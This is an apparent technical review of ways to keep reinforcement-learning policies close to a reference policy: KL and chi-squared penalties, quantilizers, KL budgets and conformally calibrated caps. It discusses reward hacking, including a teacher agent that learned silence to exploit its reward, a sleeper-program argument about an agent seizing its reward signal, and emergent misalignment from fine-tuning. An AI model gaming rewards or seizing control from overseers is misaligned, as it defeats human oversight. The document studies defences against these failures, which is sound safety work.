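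They therefore compare occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the example, the new policy spends much less time in the healthy range, a difference this comparison measures directly.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so the policy doesn't affect which states it encounters. The KL divergences also match if each token counts as an action, because the text so far records every earlier choice and only one sequence of tokens can lead to it. This no longer holds for an agent that uses tools if its environment responds unpredictably or different actions can lead to the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to give different results as developers train more agents of this kind.

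### A lower bound on true reward

Comparing occupancy measures also makes a guarantee possible. Let P be the proxy reward and R the true reward, and let J be a policy's average reward per step, with later steps discounted. Take states and actions as often as the base policy visits them, and write σ_P and σ_R for the standard deviations of the two rewards there. P is a correlated proxy if the correlation

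c = E[ (P − J(π_base, P)) × (R − J(π_base, R)) ] / (σ_P σ_R)

is greater than zero. A reward model fitted to the base policy's behaviour meets this condition if it predicts well there. If its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, c is at least 1 − ε.

The distance is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures μ_π and μ_base:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base

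where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/c) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²) ]

Each gain is the policy's improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward in question.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, P − cR, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − c².
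2. Moving from the base policy to the new one can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The unexplained part can therefore rise by at most √((1 − c²) χ²).
3. The rise in the unexplained part equals the proxy gain minus c times the true gain. Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy is at a chi-squared divergence of 1. The subtracted term is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. At a divergence of 4, the subtracted term is 1.2, and the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain.

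If the policy does anything that the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which a better policy exists but the bound's right-hand side is never positive, so a designer who relied on the bound would have to keep the base policy. The bound also only guarantees improvement relative to the base policy, which may itself be unsafe.

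### Results for insulin, lockdowns and chatbots

The table gives the true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues measured for each kind of penalty, where higher is better. In the pandemic simulator, a policy chooses the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward leaves out political costs. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Training | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic | Language model |
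|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL between state-action occupancies | −48.9 | −11.73 | Same as for actions |
| Chi-squared between state-action occupancies | −47.6 | −11.17 | Same as for actions |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | – |

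For insulin, nearly all the improvement comes from comparing occupancies rather than actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared makes little difference. Both action penalties prevent the disaster but perform slightly worse than the base policy, while both occupancy penalties get most of the way to the result of training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, even the better penalties give up most of the gain that training on the true reward achieves.

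For the language model, only the choice of divergence matters. The best results with chi-squared and KL are close, but chi-squared was much easier to tune. It beat the base policy at five of the nine strengths tested, which span a hundredfold range, while KL did so at two. Another language model also compared responses from the trained and original models. Across five runs at the best strength, the chi-squared policy won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL policy won between 12% and 54%, with the low figure coming from a run that hacked its reward. The models were small, with 1.4 billion parameters in the policy, and a larger reward model stood in for human judgement.

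An occupancy penalty is harder to build because a language model outputs the probability of each token, but no policy gives the frequency with which it will visit a state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate the log-ratio of the two occupancies, so the penalty is only as accurate as the discriminator. They had to clip the discriminator's output because training crashed without a limit.

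### How each measure treats rare behaviour

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference's, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself minus one. If the new policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. This is why a chi-squared penalty restrains nonsense text more strongly at the same penalty weight.

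Total variation distance is the amount of probability a policy moves from some actions to others, regardless of how likely those actions were before. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a limit on this distance, the best policy increases the probability only of actions that maximise the reward. A policy that increased the probability of any other action could shift some of that increase to a reward-maximising action, which would raise its reward without increasing the distance.

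With a flawed reward, the reward-maximising actions are often the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, the nonsense response C had the highest score and a reference probability of one in a million. If a total variation limit lets the policy move 10% of its probability, the policy maximises reward by moving all 10% from response A to C, which then appears 10% of the time. A limit strict enough to keep C below one in 10,000 would let the policy change only about 0.01% of its behaviour. Total variation also permits actions that the reference never takes, whereas any finite limit on KL or chi-squared divergence rules them out.

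### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of anchor in 2016, the quantilizer. It limits the ratio of probabilities directly:

1. Rank all actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their total probability under the reference reaches a chosen fraction q.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to its reference probability.

Every kept action becomes exactly 1/q times more likely than under the reference, and every other action has probability zero. (If the last action kept would overshoot q, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Then

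expected harm = Σ_kept (π_ref(a)/q) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_all π_ref(a) h(a)

The last sum is the reference's expected harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as high. The designer only needs to know that the reference rarely takes harmful actions, not which actions are harmful.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks C 0.01% of the time and B otherwise. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5 picked C 99.7% of the time. C's inflated score doesn't help it under the quantilizer, which uses only the ranking.

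Engineers can build an approximate quantilizer by sampling. For q = 0.01, they draw 1,000 responses from the reference, keep the ten with the highest scores and pick one at random. The bound still holds exactly, because the total harm in the ten responses can't exceed the total in all 1,000.

To compare the measures, suppose the reference does something harmful once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference. The table shows how common the harm could become if a designer limited KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or total variation distance to the quantilizer's value on that measure.

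| Measure | Limit | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of probabilities | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

Under the KL limit, the harm can become almost 4,000 times more common than under the ratio limit. A policy reaches these worst cases only if the proxy reward favours the harmful action strongly enough, but they are the cases an anchor is meant to guard against.

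A quantilizer has to choose whole plans or whole responses. If it chooses each step separately, the 1/q factors multiply, so even a mild q of 0.5 allows harm to become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more common over ten steps. Its bound also depends on the reference's harm rate. If the reference causes harm once in 100 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause it every time.

### Setting a price or a budget

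The simplest way to set the strictness is a price per unit of distance. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues suggests one. Their objective is to maximise

J(π, P) − λ √χ², with λ = σ_P √(1 − c²)

A correlation of 0.9 gives a penalty coefficient of 0.44σ_P, and a correlation of 0.99 lowers it to 0.14σ_P. To estimate the correlation, a team would have to measure the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour, for example by asking experts to judge it.

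In the insulin simulator, the best weight for the chi-squared occupancy penalty was 0.2σ_P. At 1σ_P, the largest weight the formula can recommend, the policy scored −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy. The bound rules out this result for a policy whose penalised score beats the base policy's, so the training or the discriminator probably didn't work well enough. A team can't assume that a larger weight is always safer in practice.

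Cohen and colleagues had trouble with prices too. They trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive-sounding replies from a simulated student. With a fixed price per token, the agent sometimes found a strategy whose reward swamped the penalty, and a price high enough to prevent this stopped it from learning at all. They replaced the price with a KL budget, a hard cap on the total divergence over a conversation:

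1. The policy network receives the remaining budget as an input.
2. One of its outputs decides what fraction of the budget to spend on the next token.
3. The program mixes the network's proposed token probabilities with the reference's until the divergence matches that amount.
4. After sampling a token, the program subtracts that token's log-ratio from the budget.

Training started with a budget of zero and raised it gradually to 10 or 20 nats.

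A budget has the advantage that the policy can't move further from the reference than it allows, however large the reward. It also covers the whole episode, so small changes that add up over many steps, as in the insulin example, use it up. Teams that track the average per token can easily miss this. Ten nats spread over a 256-token conversation is only 0.04 nats per token, but it is enough for the policy to show in every conversation a habit that the reference shows in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in terms of the total.

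Excluding a specific harm can require a very small budget. By the formula given earlier for rare behaviour in language models, keeping a one-in-a-million behaviour below 1% requires a budget of about 0.08 nats for the entire episode. Capping the probability ratio at 10,000 achieves the same. In both cases, the designer has to know the reference's harm rate, because neither the penalty weight nor the budget contains information about it.

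### Calibrating the limit on the reference's record

Designers usually know what rate of harm they can accept but not which price or budget would produce it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let them specify the acceptable rate, α, and use data from the reference to find the limit:

1. Run the reference policy and record each action and whether it broke a safety constraint.
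2. Train a new policy by any method.
3. For a given cap M, reduce the new policy's probability for each action to at most M times the reference's, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Estimate how often this capped policy would break the constraint. To do so, give each recorded action a weight equal to its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the reference.
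5. Start with a cap so low that the capped policy is the same as the reference. Raise it in small steps, and keep the last value before the estimate exceeds α.

Starting with the safest candidates avoids a selection bias. A designer who estimated the risk of every candidate and then chose the least conservative one that passed would tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated by chance.

The estimate also includes one imaginary action with the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight. If 99 recorded actions have equal weight and two broke the constraint, the estimate is 3/100, or 3%. As the cap rises, the weights become less equal. If the largest possible weight is 10 and the recorded weights add up to 90, the imaginary action alone contributes 10%. Its share is larger when the record is small, which keeps the new policy close to the reference even if the record contains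 no violations.

Rescaling can push probabilities back above the cap, so the cap alone is not a safety limit. In the earlier example, one policy chose nonsense response C 99.7% of the time. A cap of 100 cuts C to 0.01%, but the other two responses add up to only about 0.3%, so rescaling raises C to 2.9%, almost 29,000 times its reference probability. The calibration accounts for this because it calculates the weights from the rescaled policy.

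To use the capped policy, the system draws actions from the new policy and rejects some of them. It always accepts an action below the cap, and it accepts the others with probability M × π_ref/π_new. In the example, it would accept only about one action in 290, so the cap adds computing time. The method needs no retraining, and a team can change α while keeping the same two policies.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the capped policy's average loss is at most α plus a small term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. The proof needs exact weights, which take too long to compute after several rounds of training, so their program approximates them.

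The method assumes that the reference's true violation rate is at or below α. If even the lowest cap fails the test, the method falls back on the reference, which is safe only if that assumption holds. The guarantee holds only on average across contexts, so the policy could break the constraint often in a few of them. If the kinds of request change after calibration, the team may need to recalibrate.

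Two of the experiments in the paper's main text test this method. In the first, a learner chose records to add to its training data from three datasets, covering robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. Some records were off limits, with an allowed violation rate of 20%. The method kept violations within this limit while the learner's predictions improved, and in some cases the learner predicted better than one with no limit.

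In the second, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on designing biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. With α above 0.6, it found slightly better sequences than without any limit, probably because it wasted fewer trials. But a tolerance of 60% makes sense only where a failure costs no more than a wasted trial. Neither experiment tested the very low rates of harm that a safety case would need. (A third experiment, on medical questions, tests a related method that filters false claims out of finished answers.)

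### Adjusting the strictness during operation

Calibration in advance assumes that future conditions will resemble the recorded data. The alternative is to adjust the strictness after each outcome. Huang, Sharma and colleagues used this idea in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) to decide when a simulated car should switch from a fast policy to a cautious one. A neural network predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps ahead, and the program adds a safety margin. The margin grows when predictions turn out too optimistic and shrinks when they don't. If the predicted closeness plus the margin reaches a threshold, the cautious policy controls the car.

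The policies were trained at 20 to 30 metres per second, and the top speed was then raised to 40. Each run ended after a collision or after 40 seconds. The fast policy lasted 19.4 seconds on average, at 35.1 metres per second. With switching, the car lasted 37.8 seconds, at 23.9 metres per second. The formal guarantee covers how often the predictions fall outside their margin, not how often the car crashes. It also requires the cautious policy to be "eventually safe", meaning that errors become rare enough if it stays in charge long enough.

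Overman and Bayati adjust the weight λ of their AUP-style penalty in a similar way. After each action, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η (ℓ − α)

With a step size η of 0.1 and a target α of 5%, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions offset one violation. If λ stays level over time, one action in 20 is therefore a violation.

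The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Let λ_max be a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. Above it there are no losses, so λ can never rise past λ_max + η. After T actions, the average loss is therefore at most

α + ( (λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. But it says little about short runs. If λ_max is 1 and λ₀ is 0, the average loss after 100 actions could be 11 percentage points above the target, and after 10,000 actions it could still be 0.11 points above.

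The text adventure games come from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The five overseers were weaker language models, and each checked for a different kind of wrongdoing. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
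| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Violation rates followed the targets fairly closely. Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at the 5% target to short runs. At that target, the average reward was 4.5 points above the baseline's, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so it is unclear whether the agent gained anything over always playing safe.

This kind of controller learns from harm that has already happened. It is least cautious after a long run of safe actions, because each one lowers the weight. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The controller also needs to observe the loss after each action, although a delay of a few steps adds only slightly to the bound.

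They assume that the baseline action causes no loss in any situation, which is stricter than the assumption of Prinster and colleagues, who allow the reference to do harm at a rate up to α. In the games, this was true by construction, because the loss counted only violations beyond the baseline's. But a language model counted the violations. If it misses a kind of violation, the baseline may contain it, and the controller lowers the penalty because the recorded loss stays at zero.

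## Checking whether the reference itself is safe

A penalty, a budget or a calibrated cap limits how far a policy can move from its reference, but it doesn't improve the reference. If the reference does harm, or would do harm in an untested situation, a strict limit keeps the policy close to that harmful behavior. How to check a reference depends on its type, because a language model, a do-nothing rule and a fallback controller fail in different ways.

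### Close to the model, far from the person

Designers who anchor a policy to a language model usually trust the people whose writing it imitates more than they trust the model. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a policy that stays close to the model also stays close to those people. It may not, because KL divergence lacks a rule that ordinary distance follows: two towns that are each a mile from a third are at most two miles apart.

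The proof needs only one yes-or-no choice. Suppose a person never fakes a test result, the imitator fakes one 0.5% of the time, and the policy behaves exactly like the imitator. Then:

- KL(person ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.995), or 0.005 nats
- KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0
- KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never does

The same construction works for any tolerance ε up to 1. If the imitator fakes results at a rate of ε/2, the first divergence is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is below ε, and the third is still infinite.

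Training an imitator to predict a person's actions minimises the first of these divergences. This divergence is averaged over what the person does, so giving a little probability to things the person never does barely increases the imitator's loss. The KL penalty then allows a policy to do those things, because the imitator gives them some probability. For example, a policy 0.41 nats from this imitator could fake 16% of its test results.

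### Why an imitator can't rule out simple acts

Better training would shrink the leftover probability in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it can't do so in new ones. A careful imitator with no data on how a person behaves in some situation has to leave some probability on acts the person would never take there. Simple acts especially should keep some probability, since simple explanations of behaviour deserve more credence than complicated ones. An optimiser can then pick whichever of these acts earns the most reward and make it common.

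Their Theorem 1 formalises this for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any level of expected reward v below the best attainable, the theorem guarantees a policy that exceeds v from then on and whose total KL divergence from the imitator is at most

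Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(reward function) + K(E) + K(v × probability of the history so far) + d

The imitator supplies the probability of the history, and d is a constant for a small amount of search code. (The published bound is Δ/ln 2, about twice as large, but the proof supports the tighter figure.)

The proof builds a set of sleeper programs:

1. Take any program the imitator considers. Write a second one that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for a policy that earns more than v and follows it.
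2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. When E happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that start to optimise.
5. The imitator thus gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimising policy gives it. The log-ratio never exceeds Δ ln 2, so its average, the KL divergence, can't either.

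The bound does not depend on the length of the agent's future. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the agent would need at most 693 nats of KL divergence in total. Over a million tokens, that is 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.02 for the harmless change of style in the earlier example. The agent can also imitate the person with no KL divergence until something new happens, and use its allowed divergence then.

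The amount of training data matters only through K(E), because more data leave fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the difficulty developers of self-driving cars have with road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

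The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent in the real world whose surest way to permanent high reward is to take control of the reward signal away from people. If an agent instead earned its highest reward by solving a mathematics problem correctly, a small divergence from the imitator would not be concerning.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

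Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the teacher-student conversations described earlier. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with no training beyond text prediction, served as the reference and wrote the student's lines. A small sentiment model scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and an empty reply received a neutral 0.5.

With a budget of 20 nats for the conversation, the trained teacher stayed silent, the student did too, and the teacher received half a point each time. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher couldn't reliably keep the student silent, but it used nearly the whole budget to move towards silence.

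Most of the cost came in the first few replies. Some invented probabilities show why. Suppose the reference leaves the teacher's line empty 2% of the time at first, 30% of the time after one empty line, 80% after two and 95% after that. Staying silent for 20 turns then costs

ln(1/0.02) + ln(1/0.3) + ln(1/0.8) + 17 × ln(1/0.95) = 6.2 nats

If the reference gave each empty line a probability of 2% whatever came before, the KL penalty for the same silence would be 78 nats. A real teacher would presumably break the silence at some point, but the imitator continues the pattern in front of it. The policy therefore incurs most of the penalty when it starts the pattern and very little for continuing it.

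This also explains why empty replies did not become rarer in longer conversations. Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20. In the invented example, 40 silent turns use up 7.2 nats, only a sixth more than 20 silent turns do.

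GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the first of each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are about two to five percentage points, so the ordering is clear. More freedom to optimise made the teacher worse and simpler.

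Cohen and colleagues also use the budget to estimate how far the agent was from real teachers. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations, the rate corresponding to 10 nats, has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the agent, which always stayed within 10 nats of the model, was probably more than 10 nats from real teachers.

### An imitator that asks for help

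The proposed remedy changes the imitator and keeps the KL limit. A pessimistic imitator gives an act only the probability on which all of its plausible hypotheses about the person agree:

1. Rank the hypotheses by their current weight.
2. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
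4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Use what is left over as the probability of asking a person for help.

In the table, three hypotheses describe what the hospital robot's human driver would do at an unfamiliar junction.

| | Weight | Slow down | Keep speed | Reverse | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
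| Hypothesis 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |
| Ordinary imitator (weighted average) | – | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the driver would never reverse there, the ordinary imitator still gives reversing a 9% probability, which an optimiser can amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero probability, so any finite KL limit rules it out. The pessimistic imitator discards the third hypothesis when α is 0.2, but lowering α to 0.05 makes it keep all three and ask for help three times as often.

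If α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never discards that hypothesis. As long as the imitator keeps it, it never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's log-ratio to the imitator is then always at least as large as its log-ratio to the person, so a policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person, which ordinary imitation does not guarantee.

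The drawback is the amount of human attention required. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the sum of the cubed help probabilities over all time is finite. Requests for help therefore eventually become rare, but the proof allows many before then. A help probability of t^−0.4 at step t would satisfy this condition and still produce about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. A small α makes this worse. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of losing it, α has to be below one in 100 million.

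Nobody can build this imitator yet, because it needs the weights of infinitely many programs and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. They also accept that any anchor to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people.

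### How much weight the argument bears

The proof concerns a machine that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an idealisation of careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. This is a fair warning, but the proof relies on the imitator giving real weight to sleeper programs, and nobody knows whether a trained neural network gives them comparable weight.

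The experiment supports a weaker claim, that optimisation amplifies simple behaviour a reference fails to exclude. It didn't test the step from high reward to simplicity because, as the researchers point out, silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. It also had no better reference for comparison, so it can't separate the imitator's errors from the flaws of a reward that gives half a point for silence. The researchers ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and dropped one of the four because it earned much less reward. Mixtral is also weak by today's standards. A stronger model might assign a lower probability to endless silence from a teacher, or might have learned a greater variety of simple tricks.

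The no-chaining result needs none of these assumptions. It applies to any reference trained to predict people, including the supervised fine-tuned models that developers usually choose. A team can measure the gap for acts it can name:

1. List acts that a trusted person would never take but the reward might favour. Include dull ones, such as silence, endless repetition or a false report that the task is finished.
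2. Put the reference into unfamiliar situations, for example with a broken tool or contradictory instructions.
3. Write out the act by hand and have the reference score it. The sum of −ln p over the tokens is the cost in nats of always doing it in those words.
4. Repeat the act over several turns and see whether the cost per turn falls.
5. Compare the total with the KL budget or, under a penalty, multiply it by β and compare the result with the extra reward the act would earn.

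If the KL penalty for an act is smaller than the KL budget or the reward for the act, the anchor doesn't exclude it. A handwritten example of the act gives an upper limit on the penalty, because other wordings of the same act add to its probability under the reference policy.

Sampling the reference is a useful second check but is much less sensitive. If an act never appears in n independent samples, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An act that never appears in 3,000 samples could therefore still have a rate of 0.1%, and a policy 0.41 nats from the reference could raise that to 11%. At 10 nats, the policy could perform the act every time. Neither check covers situations the team failed to imagine, and the theorem is about those situations.

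### A reference that has lost good behaviour

A reference can also be unsuitable because it hardly ever does something it should. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines a common shortcut in which developers distil a large model by training a small one on its output, then train the small model on human preferences, using the distilled model as the reference. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviour and drop rare behaviour. If the large model rarely gave a careful warning, the small one may almost never give it.

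Under the threshold rule from the faulty-response example, r > β ln(1/p), with β = 0.5, a good response with a reference probability of one in 100 needs a reward above 2.3 to dominate. If distillation cuts that probability to one in a million, the response needs a reward above 6.9. The penalty is then as large as it would be for equally improbable nonsense, and training may never sample the good response at all.

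Cha and Cho first tested this with points on a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, of which the larger model covered six and the distilled model three or four. Preference training rewarded points near one chosen cluster. Across 20 random seeds, preference training before distillation gave higher reward and more consistent results than the reverse order, even when the reverse order was trained for longer. The pattern held for three training algorithms.

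They repeated the comparison with small language models, either preference-training a 360-million-parameter model and then distilling it, or distilling first and then preference-training a 135-million-parameter model. With PPO, preference-training first was better on every measure. With direct preference optimisation, it gave higher reward but covered slightly less of the original distribution. These results are weaker evidence about rare behaviour than the earlier ones, because the reward favoured text that was likely under a model trained on low-temperature samples, which is mostly common text, and because preference-training first also had the advantage of using a larger model for that step.

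Cha and Cho's account of direct preference optimisation also needs a correction. They write that the training signal vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response almost no probability. But the policy and the reference are identical at the start of training, so their log-ratios cancel and the signal is at half its maximum for every pair. The signal fades as training raises the preferred response's odds. With β = 0.5, it is under 4% of its starting size once those odds have risen about 3,000-fold. Odds that began at one in a million are still only 0.3% at that point, so their practical conclusion still holds.

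Anyone checking the reference should list the behaviours the policy must have, such as refusals and warnings, and measure how often each occurs. Teams that distil the model should repeat these measurements on the distilled version, even if the original passed.

### A safe model as the anchor for fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the narrow dataset that causes it may look almost harmless. Unlike most designers of anchors, these companies have already tested their reference, which is their own model before the customer's training.

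Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. They used the original model as the anchor, adding a KL penalty that compared the two models' token probabilities on the same training text. Another model judged the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions, which tested for broad misalignment, and to held-out questions from the same field. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

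| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the broad misalignment, though the rates stayed well above the original model's 0.1%. It also reduced the bad answers in the field itself. The researchers consider that a drawback, because the penalty acts the same way on a harmful habit as on an unusual task that a customer legitimately wants.

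A test with harmless data shows how much the penalty can block learning. The researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean division, and trained the model to simplify expressions under the new rules. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, but with the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, the same as without training. The penalty did little harm on more realistic tasks. Accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 44.6%, and in a reinforcement-learning run on school mathematics it fell from 90.7% to 87.7%.

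The best method overall did not use the anchor. It mixed in ordinary question-and-answer data amounting to 5% of the training set, choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This removed 94% of the broad misalignment on average, and the model still learned the swapped symbols. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

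The broad misalignment may be less stable than such tables suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but that the repair depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Teams testing a KL defence should therefore vary such surface features of their data before trusting the result. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty.

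*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a defense against deliberately harmful fine-tuning data. It applies the KL term only to tokens that matter for safety, so the rest of the answer can change. This might avoid the failure on swapped symbols if the method picks the right tokens.

All these defences assume the reference is aligned. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice without a penalty, then later uses the result as the starting point for a second fine-tuning job with one. If the software takes the starting checkpoint as its reference, the penalty will discourage the second job from removing the misalignment. A provider should use a model it has tested itself as the reference for every job, whichever checkpoint the job starts from.

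### When doing nothing does harm

The reference for an impact penalty is usually the inaction policy, and whether that policy is harmless depends on when it starts. Doing nothing is safe for a parked car but could cause a crash if the car is halfway through overtaking a lorry.

Suppose the car and an oncoming van are 200 m apart, each travelling at 25 m/s. They will meet in four seconds, and the car needs two seconds to pull back in. The inaction policy sends no new commands, so the car holds its speed and stays in the wrong lane. Let the attainable value be 10 with the car intact and 0 after a crash. The baselines and measures described earlier then treat pulling back in very differently from doing nothing.

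| Penalty | Pull back in | Stay in the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, all changes count | 10 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, only losses count | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction since before the trip, only losses count | 0 | 10 |

In the first row the penalty favours the crash, because the rollout predicts a crash and any escape from it counts as impact. The task reward may still be large enough to make the car pull in, even though the safety term penalises doing so. In the second row the penalty gives no guidance. The penalty discourages the dangerous choice only in the third row, where the baseline car never left its parking space.

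With a stepwise baseline, the inaction policy therefore has to be harmless from every state the agent might reach, whereas with a baseline that starts before the task, it has to be harmless from only one state. A fallback controller has to meet a requirement similar to the stepwise one, but designers of impact penalties rarely check that the inaction policy meets it.

Designers also have to choose what "do nothing" means. For a robot that is lowering a patient in a hoist, a no-op could mean repeating the last motor command, which keeps lowering the patient; holding still, which leaves the patient hanging; or cutting the power, which may drop them.

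A test can use the same simulator as the inaction rollouts:

1. Record states from normal operation, with extra ones from the middle of every manoeuvre.
2. From each state, run the inaction policy for longer than the slowest harm takes to appear.
3. Count the harmful outcomes. With none in 300 independent runs, the rate for that mix of states is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.
4. Wherever inaction does harm, replace it with a short safe plan, such as "pull back in, then stop at the roadside", and test again.

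The replacement plan makes the anchor less neutral, because someone has to decide what counts as safe. This is easy for the overtaking car, but it may take real work to define a safe stopping point for an agent halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new system.

### No worse than no agent

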